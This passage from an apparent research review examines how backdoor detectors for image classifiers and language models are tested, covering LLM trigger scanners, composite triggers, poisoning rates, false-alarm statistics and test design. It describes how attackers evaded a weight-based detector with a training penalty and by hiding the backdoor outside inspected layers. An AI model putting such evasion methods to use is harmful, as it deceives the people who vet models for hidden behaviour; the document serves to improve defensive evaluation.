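The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the tendency of models to memorise poisoned examples, which can then leak into generated text. Khilar cites a detection rate of 36 out of 41 models, with no false alarms. It is less clear that the approach works for triggers without fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 512 samples from a model whose trigger was obsessive writing about Harry Potter, only one was related to the backdoor.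 This tested the sampling step rather than the full scanner.

Collateral damage also needs a new definition, because free text has no unintended source classes. One option is to measure how often an incomplete or altered trigger activates the backdoor. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) uses such a measure, the false triggered rate, for backdoors meant to activate only when several trigger words appear in the right parts of the prompt. Without enough counterexamples in training, the rate reached 100% for one of the wrong arrangements. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar problem with single triggers, where substitute words also made backdoored models give harmful answers.

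The counterexamples used to train composite backdoors pair an incomplete trigger with a normal answer. Like WaNet's noise images, they narrow the pattern that activates the backdoor. A closer counterpart of mixed-label poisoning would train the model to answer normally when the complete trigger appears in prompts on subjects the attack does not target. Collateral damage would then be the share of those prompts that still activate the backdoor.

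### The few tests on free text

Few published tests of free-text detectors use counterexamples or an attacker who knows the detector. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes composite backdoors and their counterexamples in its evaluation of BAIT. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* includes a model trained with a penalty on differences between its internal representations of clean and triggered inputs. This training weakened all the older detectors in the comparison. *PoTS* (2025) proposes a way to verify the training process itself and tests it against a trainer who hides poisoned steps between checks.

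Khilar's experiments come closest to including both tests. The models answer questions about capital cities, and a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" makes them agree with a wrong answer the user suggests. The training data also pair honest answers with decoy phrases that share part of the trigger's wording.

The detector compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model, without running the suspect. For each token k it computes

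score(k) = ‖ΔW **x**ₖ‖,

where ΔW is the difference between the two models' weights and **x**ₖ is the token's representation in the original base model. Ordinary fine-tuning also gives some tokens high scores, so the detector measures how unusual each score is compared with scores for the same token in clean models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main results, the top-ranked token came from the trigger and not from a decoy. But every backdoored model had decoys in its training data, so the experiment can't show how much they reduce detection.

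Khilar then tested attackers who control training. One knew the formula and added a training penalty to keep the trigger's score low. The detector had identified the trigger in both models without the penalty but failed on both at all four penalty strengths. The trigger still worked every time, and clean accuracy did not change. Another attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the detector reads and filled those layers with random changes of ordinary size. The detector missed all eight of these models, and their backdoors remained fully effective.

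These results come from an artificial task and models with at most about half a billion parameters. The penalty test used only two triggers, with one training run per setting. In all eight penalised models, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places where the detector reads the weights, but not after the detector combined the scores. A better way of combining them might recover the trigger, but Khilar does not offer one, and it would need its own adaptive test.

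## How to design the tests and read their results

In the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences, about 58% of the backdoor defences considered an attacker who adapts to them. The share was about 55% at the AI conferences and 67% at the security conferences. These counts are a better guide than the review's introduction, which claims that adaptive tests almost never happen. But they don't measure how good the attacks were. Most of the thirteen defences against adversarial examples that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had also come with adaptive tests.

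Abad and colleagues write that researchers rarely consider clean-label attacks, but they give no percentage. The two most popular attacks in these papers are the BadNets patch and the blended overlay, both from 2017. The review classifies attacks as either dirty-label or clean-label, so it doesn't show how many papers tested a mixture of the two.

Over 73% of the defences were evaluated on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The review's conclusion states that 73% used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this is hard to reconcile with its finding that most papers used three datasets.

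### What the experiments found

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments, with 16 defences, five attacks and four network designs on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. Most of these defences filter the training data or repair the model, so the main measures were clean accuracy and how often the attack still worked afterwards.

A defence's results on one dataset were a poor guide to its results on another. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which picks out clean images from a poisoned training set, stopped the attacks and kept the model useful, with attack success of at most 1% and accuracy between about 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, networks defended with Metasift averaged 12.6% accuracy even without an attack, compared with about 80% for undefended networks. Abad and colleagues used every defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved some results.

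A low attack success rate can also be misleading. On CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a defence called AIBD reduced attack success to zero, but accuracy was only 3.5%. A network this inaccurate may have a low attack success rate only because it rarely predicts the target class.

A defence that passes a hard test can still fail an easy one. The old BadNets patch still worked 93.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 against Incompatibility Clustering, a defence from 2023. When Abad and colleagues repeated one patch experiment ten times, attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

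Three model-inspection detectors, tested separately on ten backdoored models per setting, tended to find successful patch attacks and miss successful Narcissus attacks. On MNIST, Narcissus worked less than 0.2% of the time, so the detectors had practically no backdoor to find.

### Poisoning rates and thresholds

The next table shows how much a detector's score can depend on the test conditions. The first column of scores comes from the detectors' original papers, and the other two come from Yang and colleagues. All the scores on backdoored models are for patch attacks.

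| Detector | Reported score, 5% poisoning | Score at 0.1% poisoning | Clean models passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN | 95 | 54 | 52 |
| BTI-DBF, looser threshold | 100 | 72 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF, stricter threshold | – | 12 | 40 |

The poisoning rate may not explain the whole drop for UNICORN and BTI-DBF, because different teams trained the models. Yang and colleagues provide a closer comparison for MM-BD and MMBD-CSO, which they tested on CIFAR-10 at two poisoning rates. In the attacks they used, every class except the target is a source. The input-aware attack computes a different trigger for each image, and the label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack.

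| Attack | Poisoning rate (%) | MM-BD (%) | MMBD-CSO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5 → 10 | 90 → 98 | 88 → 96 |
| Input-aware | 5 → 10 | 76 → 88 | 84 → 96 |
| Label-consistent | 5 → 10 | 30 → 78 | 76 → 100 |
| Bpp | 1 → 10 | 0 → 66 | 36 → 88 |

Both detectors do better at the higher rate, and MMBD-CSO's average lead shrinks from 22 points to 12.5. The choice of rate therefore affects both the detectors' measured performance and the gap between them.

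Three of these four attacks already used a 5% poisoning rate, which Abad and colleagues found to be one of the two most common in the literature. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to unusually low rates, but the higher rate is the unusual one, especially for the label-consistent attack, where poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means poisoning all 5,000 images of the target class.

Defences that filter data or repair models often do worse when there is more poison. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20% increased attack success after Spectral Signatures from 41% to 95%, and after Metasift from 8% to 68%. Part of the increase probably comes from stronger backdoors, since some of the attacks worked only about half the time on this dataset without any defence. A few defences improved as the rate rose. No single poisoning rate is hardest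 for every kind of defence, so a test should cover several, starting with the lowest at which the backdoor works reliably.

BTI-DBF does badly at either threshold. With the stricter one, its average score over the eight all-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10 is 31%, so it flags clean models about twice as often as it correctly identifies backdoored ones.

A tester can avoid relying on one threshold by plotting the ROC curve, which shows the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number but includes thresholds nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all clean models. The detection rate at a false-alarm rate the defender can accept is more useful.

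### Why scores for images and models are not comparable

Poisoned-sample detectors usually have two scores. The elimination rate is the share of poisoned images that the detector removes, and the sacrifice rate is the share of clean images it removes by mistake. Qi and colleagues mostly report elimination rates for SPECTRE and the other clustering detectors. These rates are not comparable with the detection accuracy of a model-inspection detector, which is the share of models it classifies correctly, even though both are percentages and higher is better.

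Suppose ten training sets each contain 150 poisoned images. One detector removes all the poison from five sets and none from the other five, while another removes half from every set. Both have an elimination rate of 50%, but the first leaves five backdoors in place and the second may leave all ten, because 75 poisoned images can be enough to implant a backdoor. A model-inspection detector with a detection accuracy of 50% would identify five of the ten backdoored models and, for the other five, either miss the backdoor or name the wrong target class.

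The consequences of a mistake also differ. A sacrifice rate of 4% on CIFAR-10 means losing about 2,000 of 50,000 training images, which might hardly affect the finished model. A false-alarm rate of 4% in model inspection means rejecting one good model in 25.

To compare the two approaches, a tester would have to measure what happens after the defender acts. For a poisoned-sample detector, the tester would train a new model on the filtered data and check whether the trigger still works. For a model-inspection detector, the tester would count the backdoored models the defender would accept. The common measure would be the share of cases in which a working backdoor reaches the user, reported with the data or models discarded. Even then, the poisoned-sample detector has the advantage of seeing the training set.

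### How much ten models can show

MMBD-CSO scored 70% on the mixed-label patch attack, succeeding in 35 of 50 runs. Each of ten models was tested five times, with a different random start each time. Yang and colleagues don't report how uncertain such scores are.

A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true detection rate. With an observed share p and n independent trials, the interval is

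( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The difficulty is choosing n. Running the detector again on the same model shows how much its random start matters, but it doesn't show how the detector would do on another model. If the results of two runs on the same model have a correlation of ρ, 50 runs are worth about

n = 50 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones.

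| Assumption about the five runs on each model | n | 95% interval for a score of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 50 | 56% to 81% |
| Partly alike (ρ = 0.5) | about 17 | 46% to 86% |
| Always the same result (ρ = 1) | 10 | 40% to 89% |

The truth probably lies between the first and last rows. Yang and colleagues could narrow the range by publishing the results for each model. Without them, small differences between scores mean little, and even the size of the drop from 96% with dirty labels to 70% with mixed labels is uncertain. If n is 10, the interval for 96% runs from 67% to nearly 100% and overlaps the interval for 70%.

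The pattern across attacks is stronger evidence than any single score. MMBD-CSO scored lower with mixed labels in all twelve comparisons. If mixed labels made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all twelve would fall only about once in 4,000 times. This supports the claim that mixed labels make backdoors harder for MMBD-CSO to detect, but it doesn't show how much harder.

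Testing more models would help more than doing further runs on the same ones. A tester needs about 60 models for each version of the attack to have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% level, if the true detection rate drops from 90% to 70%.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, every attack has as many backdoored models as there are clean models to compare them with. A defender who checks models from a public collection would expect far fewer backdoors. Suppose one model in 100 has one, and the detector finds 70% of the backdoors and flags 4% of clean models, as MMBD-CSO did with the mixed-label patch on CIFAR-10. The share of alarms that are correct is

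(0.70 × 0.01) / (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15.

Of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector correctly identifies 70 of them. It also flags 396 of the 9,900 clean models, so only 70 of these 466 alarms, about 15%, are correct. The detector may also flag some of the other 30 backdoored models but name the wrong target class, which doesn't count as a detection. Even if it flagged all 30, only about a fifth of its alarms would be for backdoored models.

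| Models with a backdoor | Correct alarms (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 66 |
| 1 in 100 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 |

An alarm from this detector justifies examining a model more closely, but hardly justifies discarding it. A pass lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.3%, assuming the detector passes all 30 of the backdoors it doesn't identify.

When backdoors are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 70% to 96% would increase the share of correct alarms from 15% to 20%. Reducing false alarms from 4% to 1% would increase it to 41%. But the 4% is a rough estimate, based on two alarms in 50 runs on ten clean models. Even if all 50 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. The share of correct alarms would be 39% at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end.

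Given this, UNICORN's 54% looks much worse. It flagged 48% of clean models, so only 1% to 2% of its alarms would be for models with a backdoor, and the defender could do about as well by picking models at random.

### A fair comparison of the two tests

To learn whether mixed labels or an adaptive trigger makes a backdoor harder to detect, a tester can switch each on and off separately. For the cats-to-dogs attack on CIFAR-10, this gives four versions with 100 triggered images each.

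| Version | Trigger | Labels of the triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | patch | 100 cats labelled "dog" |
| Mixed labels only | patch | 50 cats labelled "dog", 50 images from the other eight classes labelled correctly |
| Adaptation only | designed against the detector | 100 cats labelled "dog" |
| Both | designed against the detector | 50 cats labelled "dog", 50 images from the other eight classes labelled correctly |

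The fourth version, which combines both changes, shows whether they reinforce each other. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the ordinary backdoors, 75% with mixed labels only and 85% with adaptation only. If the two drops added up, it would find 65% with both changes. Finding only 40% would mean that the changes reinforce each other, while finding 75% would mean that the adaptive trigger makes detection no harder once the labels are mixed.

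In this design the adaptation can change only the trigger. Adaptive-Blend wouldn't be suitable, because it already mixes labels in its own way. A trigger with features of the target class, as in Adaptive-Blend-2, would work for a test of MMBD-CSO. Against a detector that rests on a different assumption, the same trigger would be a reused attack rather than one built for that detector.

The four versions have the same total number of triggered images, but the mixed-label ones have only half as many mislabelled cats. A fifth version, with the patch on 50 mislabelled cats and no other images, would control for this difference. If a detector does worse on mixed labels than on both dirty-label versions, neither the number of mislabelled images nor the total number of triggered images explains the result.

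Attack success should also match. The tester could require the trigger to work on between 88% and 92% of cats, train more models than necessary, and discard those outside the range before running any detector. The tester should also record collateral damage for each remaining model, to see whether the detector more often misses models with less of it. Testing the trigger on clean models would show whether it works without poisoning, as the optimised trigger of Guo and colleagues did.

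The comparison also needs the unmodified detector, which is missing from the published results on both Adaptive-Blend attacks.

Before the test, the tester should set each detector's threshold to the same false-alarm rate, for example 5%, using clean models that are not used again. Ten models are far too few, because one false alarm is already a rate of 10%. With 100 models, if a threshold flags five, the true rate is roughly 2% to 11%. The tester can then check the threshold on a second set of clean models.

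Real training data also contain wrong labels that no attacker put there. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2024) simulated such errors and poor-quality data in *BackdoorMBTI*, a toolkit for testing defences on images, text and audio. This noise had little effect on the attacks but affected the defences considerably, generally improving them. A comparison should therefore use the same amount of noise in every version.

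### Stating what the attacker knows

Abbasi and colleagues call for more evaluations that take the attacker into account, but "adaptive attacker" can mean many things. Abad and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have full access to the model, training process and data, from black-box attackers, who have very limited access. Everything in between is grey-box, which includes both an attacker who knows the detector but can only add 50 pictures and one who has never heard of the detector but chooses the training settings. A test report should list separately what the attacker knows about the detector, the data and the network, what they can change, and how many trial models they can train.

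The mixed-label attacker described by Yang and colleagues has no substitute model to test on, yet the team needed trained models to find the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still works well. A real attacker without a substitute model would have to guess the rate. Poisoning too few images would produce a weak backdoor, and poisoning too many might make it easier to detect. The low rates are still a sensible choice for a hard test, but they assume that the attacker has either some luck or more resources than the description suggests.

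### How strong an attacker to demand

One objection to harder tests is the computing time and work they require. The successful experiments of Abad and colleagues took more than 170 days of computing time, and the whole study used up a year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. The comparison outlined here would also take a lot of computing, with 500 training runs for one trigger on one dataset (five versions with 60 models each, plus 200 clean models). Yang and colleagues trained 200 models for their main CIFAR-10 results, which cover 19 attacks. For adaptive attacks, testers must also design a new attack for each detector.

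But teams can share much of this work. If the first team publishes its models, others can test new detectors on the clean, ordinary and mixed-label ones and train only new adaptive versions. A team with a small budget could also test fewer attacks on more models, though this conflicts with the advice of Abad and colleagues to use varied datasets and network designs. For a claim about mixed labels, 60 models of one attack may be more useful than ten models each of six attacks that differ in several ways.

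The other objection is that the attackers in these tests may be unrealistic. An attacker may not know which detector a buyer will use, and many attackers may never try anything more elaborate than a patch. If reviewers keep demanding stronger attackers, every detector will eventually fail, including some that would stop most real attacks. A detector that catches only simple backdoors is still useful if it takes little compute and rarely raises false alarms.

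This is a good argument against treating one failure as proof that a detector is worthless, but a weaker one against the two tests themselves. A mixed-label attack needs no knowledge of the detector and only a few dozen extra pictures. Attackers can read about published detectors and need to prepare only for those that buyers are likely to use. The demand for stronger attackers can also stop at the attacker the detector is supposed to handle. Testers can report results against stronger attackers separately to show where the protection ends.

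That point depends on how people will use the detector. If the detector only has to handle attackers who add training data, MMBD-CSO's 40% on the Bypass attack was measured against a stronger attacker than it needs to handle. But in Yang and colleagues' example, a government agency buys a finished model. A seller who planted a backdoor in that model would also have controlled its training, so the Bypass attack is a realistic test for the agency.
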